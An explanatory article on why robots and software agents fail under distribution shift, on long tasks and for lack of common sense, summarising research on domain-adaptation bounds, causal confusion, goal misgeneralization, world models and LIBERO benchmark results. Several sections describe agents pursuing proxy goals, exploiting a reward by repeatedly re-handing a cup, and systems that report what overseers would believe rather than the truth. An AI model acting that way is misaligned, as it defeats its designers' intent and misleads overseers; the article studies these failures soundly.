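# Why autonomous AI systems fail under changed conditions, on long tasks and for lack of common sense

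## Agents, changed conditions, long tasks and common sense

An autonomous AI system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, then chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each step. Examples include driverless cars, household robots and software agents, which are programs built on a language model that browse the web, write code or send messages on someone's behalf. Many work well in the conditions in which their makers trained and tested them, but fail in use. A robot may fail in a kitchen with unfamiliar cupboards, and a software agent may lose track of its task after four hours. Sometimes a system fails because the task depends on a condition so obvious that nobody thought to mention it.

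*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes autonomy from ordinary automation by active decision making. A factory welding robot also uses sensor readings to correct its movements, but engineers have arranged the factory so that the robot meets few surprises, and human supervisors step in when it does. Engineers can't arrange a stranger's kitchen that way, so a household robot has to cope with combinations of objects, people and requests that its designers could not list in advance.

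### The agent loop

An agent is any system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and carries it out. Suppose someone asks a household robot to fetch a cup. Its cameras record the kitchen, its software works out roughly what is where and picks a movement, and its arm moves. The cameras then record a slightly different kitchen, and the cycle repeats. For a software agent the observation is usually text, such as a web page or an error message, and the action is a click or a command.

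Gammelli and colleagues, who call the loop See-Think-Act, stress that a robot's actions shape what it observes next. If the arm stops short of the cup, the next image shows the remaining gap and the robot can close it, but if the arm knocks the cup over, every later image shows a scene that the robot has spoiled. Real machines also run several loops at once, at different speeds. In the book's example of a drone, object detection handles about 30 camera frames a second and the flight controller works at about 200 cycles a second, while the three-dimensional map updates only about twice a second. The drone can therefore respond correctly to a map that is half a second out of date.

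The state is the actual situation, and the observation is the data the sensors provide. A cup hidden behind the kettle is part of the state but not of the observation. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, written π(a | o), which is the probability of taking action a after observing o. In some robots, the policy is one large network, called a vision-language-action model, that takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements.

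Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, a person steers the arm through a few hundred successful fetches while the computer records each situation s and the action a the person took. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, then adjusts the policy's parameters θ to minimise the average of ℓ(π_θ(s), a) over the recorded pairs, where ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the person's. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the method assumes that the person acts optimally and that the right action for a situation can be inferred from the recordings. The average covers only situations the person got into, so if the person never dropped a cup, the recordings contain no example of what to do about a dropped one.

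The other way is training by reward. The designer writes a rule that awards a number after every step, say 1 when the cup reaches the owner's hand and 0 otherwise, and an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a cup delivered on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so delivering it sooner is worth more. The reward is the designer's stand-in for what the owner wants. A policy may learn a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it later, which is called goal misgeneralization.

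### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. The standard way to put a number on its effect is to compare two averages. Let P be the distribution of situations in training and Q the distribution in deployment. For a model f that predicts an outcome Y from an input X, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, write the gap as

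E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the expected loss in deployment minus the expected loss in training. For the robot, X could be the camera image and Y the grip that would work.

Suppose the robot drops 2% of mugs and 20% of wine glasses, and that 90% of its training cups were mugs. Its expected drop rate in training is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. In a home where 70% of the cups are wine glasses, the rate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%. The rate is nearly four times as high, although the robot handles each kind of cup as well as before.

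Cai and colleagues split the gap in performance between training and deployment into three terms. The first covers a larger share of hard but familiar cases, such as glasses. The second covers a change in the relation between input and outcome. For example, the new mugs look like the old ones but have heavier bases, so the same image calls for a different grip. The third covers inputs that were rare or absent in training, such as a tea bowl without a handle. To separate these terms, Cai and colleagues compare the two settings only over inputs common to both, since they can't know how the model would have done in training on an input that never occurred there. An engineer can sometimes deal with the glasses by giving more weight to those already in the data, but the tea bowls call for new examples.

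A predictor only receives inputs, but an agent also changes the world, so more can go wrong. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one turn of the loop into the parts that generate it:

p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s′ is the next state and r the reward. Reading from left to right, the factors are the scene, what the sensors make of it, the action taken, how the world responds, and how the result scores. Any of them can change:

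- **Inputs.** The cups are on a different shelf when the robot starts, or they are in the old place but a scratched lens blurs them.
- **The world's response.** A wet cup slips out of a grip that held dry ones.
- **What counts as success.** The new owner accepts only a clean cup.
- **The policy's implementation.** Engineers compress the network to fit a cheaper chip, and the same image now leads to a slightly different movement.

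Evidence that a robot copes with one of these changes doesn't show that it copes with the others, which is the main reason Wibowo and colleagues give for naming the part that changed. They also show how two changes can hide each other. In a kitchen version of their example, the cup stands on the left 70% of the time in the training home and 30% of the time in the new home, but the camera in the new home mirrors the picture. The camera therefore shows the cup on the left 70% of the time in both homes, and an engineer who checked only the images would notice nothing unusual until the arm reached the wrong way.

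The timing of a change also matters. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a set of tests for robot arms, separates static shifts, which the tester sets up before a run, from runtime shifts, which occur during it. If someone moves the cup to another shelf overnight, the robot has to apply its training to the new position. If someone moves it while the arm is reaching, the robot also has to notice and change course. Movement counts as a shift only if it follows different rules from the movement in training. A dog trotting around the kitchen changes every image, but it causes a shift only if its habits differ from those of the dogs in training.

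The literature disagrees about whether one borderline case counts as distribution shift. A cloned policy makes a small mistake and ends up in a situation the demonstrator rarely encountered, although nothing in the kitchen has changed. Wibowo and colleagues treat this as a gap in the data's coverage, not a shift, because every mechanism that generates the interaction is the same as before. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) calls it a shift, as work on imitation usually does. The wider usage is probably more convenient for explaining a failure, since the policy faces an unfamiliar input whether or not the environment has changed, though the remedy may well differ.

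### Long tasks, long contexts and memory

The task horizon is the number of dependent steps that a task requires. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes it from context length and long-term memory, which people often confuse with it. The task horizon is a property of the task, whoever attempts it. Context length is a property of the model, and is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it can take in at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session is still available at a later one.

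A long task, a long context and long-term memory can each occur without the others. A robot tidying an entire house faces a long task, but it may need only a short context if its software keeps a brief note ("kitchen done, hall done") and discards the rest. The risk is that it discards something it needs later. A model may read a four-hundred-page household manual in one pass and still retain nothing from the day before. A robot that remembers which cup its owner likes has long-term memory, even if each fetch takes only a dozen steps. If someone blames a robot's failure to tidy a house on "memory", buying a model with a longer context may not fix the problem.

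The software that keeps those notes is part of the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools, stores information and retries failed steps. The same model can run in different harnesses, so a failure on a long task may come from the model or the harness. The term "time horizon" describes an agent's ability, though it can be mistaken for a property of the task. It means the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the agent completes at a fixed success rate, commonly 50%.

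*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning, which is deciding which steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying those steps out. It separates both from knowledge, which is information about the kinds of step and how to combine them. A robot fetching a cup has planned badly if it reaches for the cup before opening the cupboard door. If it opens the door, reaches in and knocks the cup off the shelf, its plan was sound but it executed the plan badly. The robot fails to deliver the cup in both cases, so the outcome alone doesn't show which kind of error it made. Sinha and colleagues argue that observers have misread execution errors as failures of reasoning. They think that a model that follows the right plan for many steps and then makes a mistake had the plan all along.

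### Common sense and the frame problem

"Common sense" is a vague term, which causes much of the argument about whether machines have it. A working definition is acting on implicit constraints, meaning conditions that any adult would take for granted and nobody states. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, look for cases in which such a condition overrides a conspicuous cue. In a kitchen, for example, the cue might be the nearest cup, and the unstated condition that somebody will drink from it.

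The five families of constraint that Li and colleagues list also apply in the kitchen. The cup has to end up where the tea is (presence). An egg cup is too small for a mug of tea (capability), and a cracked cup will not hold tea (validity). The coffee machine down the hall may not supply cups (scope). The clean cups may be in a dishwasher that is still running (procedural).

An agent can make the correct choice without taking account of the constraint, so Li and colleagues ask whether the choice changes when the constraint is removed. For example, a robot should wash a dirty cup if its owner wants it for tea, but it doesn't need to if the owner wants the cup to catch a drip under the sink. A robot that washes the cup in both cases is following a cautious habit, which would look like common sense if only the tea case were tested.

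In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty in logic, the frame problem: how to state what an action changes without also stating everything it leaves alone, which can take almost M × N extra rules for M actions and N properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved this technical version by formalising the assumption that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary, but a broader question that philosophers drew from it remains open: how a system could tell which facts are relevant. In the entry's example, a robot takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard and must work out that the teapot has not moved but a spoon resting in the cup has.

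### Four questions about a failure

Suppose the robot drives its arm into a glass cupboard door. Four questions help to locate the fault. The first is what the system perceived, since the camera may have caught a faint reflection or nothing at all. The second is how it interpreted that input, since it may have taken the glass for open air. The third is what it chose to do. Reaching straight for the cup would have been sensible if there had been no door, so the choice may have been reasonable given that interpretation. The fourth is whether it could hand over by stopping and asking someone who was able to help in time.

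The first three questions have a precedent in work on human operators. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions that a designer might automate into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. The four questions above don't treat implementation separately because choosing an action and performing it are hard to tell apart in a network that turns images directly into movements. A hand that slips is best treated as part of the third question. Handing over needs its own question because autonomy means working without constant supervision. A robot that asks for help at every step saves its owner no work, but it still needs to be able to ask when its answers to the other three questions are bad.

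These causes usually occur together. Suppose a robot learned from demonstrations in which the cup always stood at the front of a low shelf, but its new owner keeps cups at the back of a high one. Its first reach falls short and tips the cup over. The demonstrations seldom included a fallen cup, and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* notes that further errors are more likely in such rarely visited states. The task now takes thirty steps instead of a dozen, which gives the robot more chances to make mistakes. If a language model is doing the planning, the record of failed attempts in its context may also make further errors more frequent, an effect called self-conditioning. Eventually the robot picks up the only cup within easy reach, which holds the owner's paintbrushes, empties it and brings it over. An observer would call this a lack of common sense, but the robot would have had no reason to go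 near the brushes if a cup had been at the front of a low shelf, as in the demonstrations.

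## Why success in training does not carry over to new conditions

A larger share of wine glasses only makes the robot's familiar mistakes more frequent. Other failures happen because the agent learned a rule that was right only in the place where it learned it. Suppose a robot can use either of two cues to judge whether a cup is clean. Cue A is whether the inside looks stained, which gives the right answer 90% of the time in any home. Cue B is whether the cup is on the shelf. In the training home, people put cups away only after washing them, so cue B is right 95% of the time. In the next home, somebody puts used cups back on the shelf and leaves the washed ones by the sink, so cue B is right only 40% of the time.

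A learner that minimises training error picks the shelf, which gives 5% error in training, over the stain, which gives 10%. In the new home it then gets about 60% of the cups wrong, when using the stain would have kept the error to about 10%. More recordings from the training home would only strengthen the evidence for the shelf, and a test on held-out recordings from the same home would also favour it.

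Letting the learner use both cues doesn't help either. If the cues' errors are independent, the cues conflict for about 14% of the cups in the training home (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90), and the shelf is right for about two thirds of those. The most accurate rule for that home therefore follows the shelf whenever the cues conflict, which amounts to ignoring the stain. In the new home the cues conflict for about 58% of the cups, and the stain is right for 93% of those.

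To prefer the stain, the learner needs information that its training data lack, which could come from cups in other homes. If a fraction q of the training cups came from the second home, cue B would be right with probability 0.95 − 0.55q, so the stain would become the better cue once q passed about 9%.

### What a bound on the error guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a ceiling on the error that a rule can make in a new place. They call the training home the source domain S and the new home the target domain T. For every rule h in the set H of rules that the learner can choose from, the error ε satisfies

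ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves. For any two rules in H, how often they give different answers can vary between the two homes. The distance d is twice the largest such difference in frequency across all pairs of rules.

The proof compares h with h*, the rule with the lowest combined error in the two homes. In the new home, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. This disagreement rate differs from the one in the training home by at most half of d. In the training home, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two rules' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

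If the stain and the shelf are the only rules available, half of d is 0.58 − 0.14 = 0.44, and λ is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, because the stain is wrong 10% of the time in each home. The bound on the shelf's error in the new home is 0.05 + 0.44 + 0.20 = 0.69, and its actual error there is 0.60. For the stain, the bound is 0.10 + 0.44 + 0.20 = 0.74, and the actual error is 0.10. The bound holds for both rules, but it is lower for the shelf, which does far worse in the new home. Since d and λ are the same for every rule, choosing the rule with the lowest bound is the same as choosing the one with the lowest training error.

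The bound guarantees that training success carries over when the distance between the two homes, measured with the rules in H, is small and at least one of those rules works in both homes. An engineer can check the first condition without knowing any right answers, roughly by training a classifier to tell which home a photograph came from. If the classifier fails, the distance is small. Checking the second condition, that λ is small, requires right answers from the new home, which the engineer usually lacks.

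*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no algorithm can be sure to succeed under weaker assumptions if it receives no labelled examples from the target. Its simplest example is a row of evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points make up the source and are all labelled 0, while the even-numbered points make up the target and are all labelled 1. The two domains look well matched because their inputs are close together and no point changes its label. Yet a learner that always answers 0 makes no errors on the source and gets every target point wrong. Here λ is nearly 1, and the learner cannot detect this from the training data or the unlabelled target points.

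The same paper shows that giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions does not always help. For some pairs of tasks with identical training data, this re-weighting greatly improves the result on one task and ruins it on the other. The theorems rule out only a guarantee of success. Animals, people and machines do adapt to new surroundings, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues acknowledge, so successful adaptation must depend on some further fact about how the training conditions and the new ones are related.

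### Copying the action but not its cause

A misleading cue can do damage even if the surroundings stay the same. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a policy that learns to drive by copying a human. Its camera image includes the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The human brakes because of a pedestrian. But a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the light predicts braking very well, and it is much easier to detect than a pedestrian.

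Suppose that in 200 frames of video the driver brakes once, for 20 frames, and that the brake light shows what the pedal was doing one frame earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on matches the driver in 198 of the 200 frames. It is wrong only in the frame where the driver starts to brake and the frame where the driver stops, which are the only two frames in which the driver's action changes. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy itself brakes, so if the light starts off, the policy never brakes.

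De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine contrast this policy with one that has the same network but a masked dashboard. Because the second policy can't use the light, it has to learn to respond to the pedestrian, and it drives well. The first policy has more information but drives worse. This is the sign of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on what causes it.

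In simple control tasks and Atari games, de Haan and colleagues produced the effect that the brake light example illustrates. They added the previous action to the policy's input. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Policies with this extra input matched the actions in held-out recordings almost perfectly. In Pong, they matched the recordings better than policies without it but scored lower when they played the game. With many more demonstrations, they caught up in some tasks but not in others.

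De Haan and colleagues also reprint results that Wang and colleagues obtained with simulated driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and had roughly twice as many collisions and interventions. The number of collisions varied a lot from run to run, so the factor of two is approximate.

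These failures are hard to catch beforehand because the usual check compares the policy's actions with recordings of an expert. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes policies that have low open-loop error but perform poorly in a closed loop. The light still works as a cue in an open-loop test because the expert's actions determine every input, whereas in a closed loop the inputs depend on the policy's own actions.

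Switching the light on by hand and watching whether the driver brakes would settle the matter. In causal notation, p(brake | light on) is high, but p(brake | do(light on)), the probability of braking when someone sets the light from outside, is no higher than when the light is off. De Haan and colleagues base their remedy on this difference. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of true causes, and they train a single network that can act on any of those sets. They then look for the right set by asking the expert about situations where the candidate policies disagree, or by running the candidates and comparing their rewards.

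Both methods need more than recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs only recordings, but only because it assumes from the start that the previous action is the misleading cue, which it calls the copycat problem. Pfrommer and colleagues instead rely on the fact that an engineer can usually choose the state in which a demonstration starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that the expert responded to, though they apply it only to two simple control tasks. In each case, someone has to supply either an experiment or a fact about the misleading cue.

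### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Rewards don't remove the difficulty, because a reward measures how well the agent did but doesn't identify which feature of the situation earned the points. In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many different computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay against the wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents dodged and jumped as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

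The agents' failure was what Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent but appears to maximise some other reward. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which an agent forgets how to play and dies or gets stuck. Goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills rather than memorise a sequence of moves. A substitute for the real goal must also coincide with it in training but not later. The varied CoinRun levels taught the agents to jump very well, but the variety gave them no information about whether the coin was the goal, because the coin never moved.

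When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the new levels, and larger shares helped further. The learner in the cups example needed more, 9%, because the shelf was a better cue than the stain in training and the new cups had to outweigh that advantage. In CoinRun, fetching the coin and running to the end earned exactly the same reward, so a few levels with the coin elsewhere were probably enough to make the agents favor the coin.

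Varying the training conditions does not always easily prevent an agent from learning a substitute for the intended goal. In a maze game with a piece of cheese as the reward, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, although the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese's location. In another maze, the reward was a yellow line, and in the test the agent could choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, but the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Which substitute an agent learns seems to depend on what is easy for its network to learn, and nobody can tell that from the reward.

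It is safer to treat an agent's "goal" as a description of its behaviour than as something stored inside it. The CoinRun agents had two trained parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times, leaving the spot the critic rated highest. The two parts had therefore learned different things, roughly "go right" for the actor and "be at the wall" for the critic.

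Any behaviour could be described as pursuing some goal, so Langosco and colleagues compare how probable a path is under goal-seeking policies and under policies without a goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for the path of an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

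Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level collected it slightly more often than a policy that could not see coins would have by accident. A paper that shares the game's name, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a similar small excess and attributes it to trained agents being better at staying alive. It also claims a fix, in which the agent kept learning in the changed levels without receiving any reward there and then generalised correctly. This is easier than coping with the changed levels on first sight, but it is realistic, since a robot can often look around a new home before its performance is judged.

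*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that, unlike the one in CoinRun, had a way to notice its mistake. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, gaining points for each correct sphere and losing points for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order moved around with the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this partner too and steadily lost points, even though its inputs included its past rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and scored about zero, which was better than its score from following the wrong partner.

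The score distinguishes this failure from exploiting a badly specified reward, which people often confuse with it. Suppose a robot earns a point each time a cup reaches its owner's hand. If it keeps taking the cup back and handing it over again, it scores very well, and the designer's rule is at fault. Suppose instead that the owner always sat in the armchair during training, and the robot now carries the cup to the empty armchair while the owner waits in the garden. It scores nothing. The rule is fine in this case, so rewriting it would not help, but training with the owner in different places might.

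The same pattern can appear in a language model given only a few examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then worked out a sum. It also responded correctly when there were one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" In all ten samples, asking a question before answering had matched the intended behaviour. Gopher is an old model, and this test does not show how often current models make the same mistake.

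In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest question-answering system, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a system reads weather measurements and says whether the sun was shining, which its developers can't observe directly. An honest system reports what it believes, while another possible system reports whatever the developers would judge to be true. As long as the developers judge correctly, both systems give the same answers and earn the same reward. Training may still produce the honest one by luck or because of some bias in the network, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that examine the inside of the network.

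### The taxi model and the forced detours

A model may also do well in training without relying on any single cue that an engineer could identify and remove. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on directions through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and the turns between them, and the model learned to predict the next turn. It never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the street lengths were slightly altered, and a third from random walks.

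On new journeys, all three models gave legal routes at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a way to the destination, and the model continued from there. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

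| Training routes | No detours | 1% per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

At a detour rate of 1%, only about one in three test routes included a detour, assuming they were about as long as the shortest-path training sequences, which averaged about 40 tokens. The share of valid routes still fell by 30 percentage points, so by this rough estimate a single detour nearly always made a route invalid. The random-walk model, whose training routes wandered widely, was barely affected by detours until half the turns were forced. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello, where a model trained on artificial games withstood forced moves and one trained on championship games failed immediately.

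Vafa and colleagues argue that the models never acquired a coherent map. Nearly perfect prediction of the next turn doesn't show that they did, as a variant of Connect Four illustrates. In this variant, the board has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and the players continue until it is full. A program that has no information about the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

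They therefore devised a stricter test, based on the fact that two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. The shortest-path model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50, where a true map would score 1. When they drew the map that best fitted the random-walk model's routes, it contained flyovers that don't exist and streets that ran in impossible directions. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to Manhattan, so random errors alone don't explain the result.

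Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. From that activity, they could identify which intersection the taxi had reached with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. When they edited the activity to encode a place next to the destination, the model's next turn led to the destination, which shows that the model uses this information to choose its turns. The activity encoded the streets a little less clearly. Given an intersection and a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection was the strongest for 77% of the streets and among the five strongest for 93%.

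In their account, the model has a good map but loses track of the taxi's position on it. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, noise can activate the pattern for another intersection. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at that intersection but is illegal at the taxi's actual position. The signal is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. This combination makes up 0.1% of the positions on ordinary rides, but it made up 5.4% in a test like the one behind the distorted map. A single forced turn does no particular harm, but repeated ones keep pushing the taxi away from its destination and into this rare condition. Removing the noise reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

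Beckmann and colleagues also reply to the stricter test. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed, the model had located both taxis at the correct shared intersection. Moving the destination further away lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the routes to the intersection stayed the same. The test appears to measure how difficult the rest of the ride is.

This is strong evidence about the random-walk model, because Beckmann and colleagues changed the suspected cause and the failures largely went away. It is weaker as a defence of the shortest-path models, which broke down at detour rates that the random-walk model handled well. Bad routes alone don't show whether a model lacks a map or loses its place on a good one. Engineers need to know which, because a model without a map needs more varied training routes, while one that loses its place may need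 a better way of tracking its position.

### What an agent must know to cope with every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent with low regret across a wide enough set of shifts in conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Regret is the difference between the expected score of the best possible policy and that of the agent's policy. A causal model represents which variables influence which others and how strongly. The model is exact if the agent is optimal under every shift in the set. If the agent's regret is at most δ, the errors in the model grow in proportion to δ as long as δ is small.

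The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose, for example, that a robot earns a point for stating correctly whether a cup in a closed box is clean or dirty. An experimenter tells it that with probability q someone has dirtied the cup, and that otherwise everything is as usual. If p is the usual share of dirty cups, the probability that the cup is dirty is q + (1 − q)p, and the best answer changes from "clean" to "dirty" when this probability reaches one half. A robot that always gives the best answer and switches when q reaches 0.375 must be using p = 0.2.

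The experimenter can then add that somebody moved every cup in the house to the shelf before taking this one from it. If the robot still switches at the same point, it has not treated being on the shelf as a cause of being clean. A robot that relied on cue B would switch too late and lose points. Richens and Everitt combine many such interventions to recover the whole network of causes that affect the score, including those the agent can't observe.

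The result rests on demanding assumptions. The agent has to do well under every combination of local interventions on all the variables in the environment, where a local intervention sets or transforms one variable without reference to the others. The best policy must also depend on how those variables are distributed, because otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. The result holds only for "almost all" environments, since in a few finely balanced ones a variable can change without affecting the best choice. It does not cover changes in what counts as success or shifts that introduce new variables.

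The agent also receives a description of each shift. This makes its task easier, so it would need at least the same knowledge without the description. A robot in a real kitchen would also have to work out what had changed, which Wibowo and colleagues list as an open problem.

The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, and of its assumptions this one fits autonomous systems least well. It holds for labelling a photograph but not for reaching for a cup. Richens and Everitt expected the proof to extend to decisions that do change the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of such decisions.

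A related theorem concerns agents that can reach a wide range of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings. But it also notes that if every state looks the same to an agent, its best policy may not depend on how the world works, in which case nobody can recover a model of the world from its behaviour. The goals used in the original proof also only require an agent to tell which of two events is more likely if it moves at random, not to move intelligently.

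In the 2024 theorem, "learned a causal model" means that the agent's policies, taken together across all the shifts, contain the same information as the model. The theorem does not specify how the network stores that information. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any of these shifts, but the policy still has to be computed from the model. If Beckmann and colleagues are right about the taxi model, it contained the information it needed but failed to navigate because it could not use that information reliably.

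None of this explains how to build such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it a reason to learn causes. But the agent can learn only what it can infer from its data. In recordings from the training home, whether a cup is clean correlates with whether it is on the shelf. The recordings would look the same if people shelved cups because they were clean or if a self-cleaning shelf washed whatever stood on it. If someone has just put a used cup on the shelf, the agent should judge it dirty in the first case and clean in the second. No amount of further recording in that home will distinguish the two cases unless somebody moves a cup.

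## How much performance robots and software agents lose when conditions change

In a simulator, testers can easily change one condition at a time, such as the position of a cup, and count how many more tasks a robot fails. The standard set of tasks for robot arms is LIBERO, which Liu and colleagues released in 2023. In each task, an arm at a simulated table receives an instruction, such as to pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket. The test conditions closely resemble the training conditions, and the best models now succeed more than 95% of the time.

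Later versions of the LIBERO robot benchmark change the test conditions. LIBERO-PRO (2025) changes the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and showed that some models relied on memorised behaviour. LIBERO-Plus (2026) adds changes of increasing severity, all made before the run starts. LIBERO-Pro2.0 (October 2026) also changes conditions while the arm is moving.

Its developers noticed three failures in models that score well on the original tasks. When they took the target object away, the models still went through the motion of grasping it. When they moved the object, the arm still went to the old place. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless tokens, the arm moved almost exactly as before. This looks like memorisation, though the developers add that such examples don't prove it.

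The benchmark is built from four LIBERO suites, which hold 40 tasks in all. The full test uses two tasks from each suite and applies 22 static shifts and 20 runtime shifts. Seventeen published policies were tested as released, and the table gives success rates for four of them. OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 are vision-language-action models, while LingBot-VA is a "world-action model", which also uses predictions of how the scene will develop. The rows for single changes cover static shifts and show average scores across the four suites.

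| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 97% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Average of 22 static shifts | 59% | 67% | 71% | 69% |
| Average of 20 runtime shifts | 65% | 74% | 77% | 82% |
| Reworded instruction | 95% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Partly blocked view | 66% | 77% | 85% | 93% |
| Different robot state | 43% | 79% | 78% | 99% |
| Target object moved | 36% | 73% | 73% | 60% |
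| Destination moved | 26% | 64% | 63% | 57% |
| Obstacle in the arm's path | 12% | 18% | 17% | 89% |
| Different camera calibration | 15% | 0% | 16% | 6% |

Across all 17 policies, performance fell by an average of about 32 percentage points under the static shifts and 26.5 under the runtime shifts. These averages combine changes that had almost no effect with changes that left a policy unable to do the task at all.

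Rewording the instruction hardly affected these four models. They may understand paraphrases, or they may make little use of the instruction, since some models moved in much the same way when it was meaningless. Testing only with reworded instructions can't show which explanation is right.

Changing the camera lowered performance more on average than any other single change in the table. Moving a cup makes one part of the image unfamiliar, but changing the camera alters how every part of the image corresponds to the tabletop, so the movement the policy learned for a given image is wrong wherever the cup stands. Adding an obstacle lowered performance nearly as much for most policies. LingBot-VA still scored 89% with an obstacle, which is hard to explain. The two other world-action models in the test scored 14% and 20%, so predicting the scene isn't enough by itself to produce a high score.

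One static shift not shown in the table, the only one in the benchmark's "execution" category, lowered most policies' scores even more. Under it, 15 of the 17 policies scored 5% or below. The tasks were still possible, since X-VLA scored 72% and LingBot-VA 87%.

A model's score on the original tasks is a poor guide to how well it will do when conditions change. FastWAM beat π0.5 by 97.8% to 93.3% when nothing changed, but lost to it by 55.9% to 66.7% under static shifts. All these figures come from simulation. Physical robots might do better, because an engineer can often recalibrate a camera before use, or worse, because grippers wear out.

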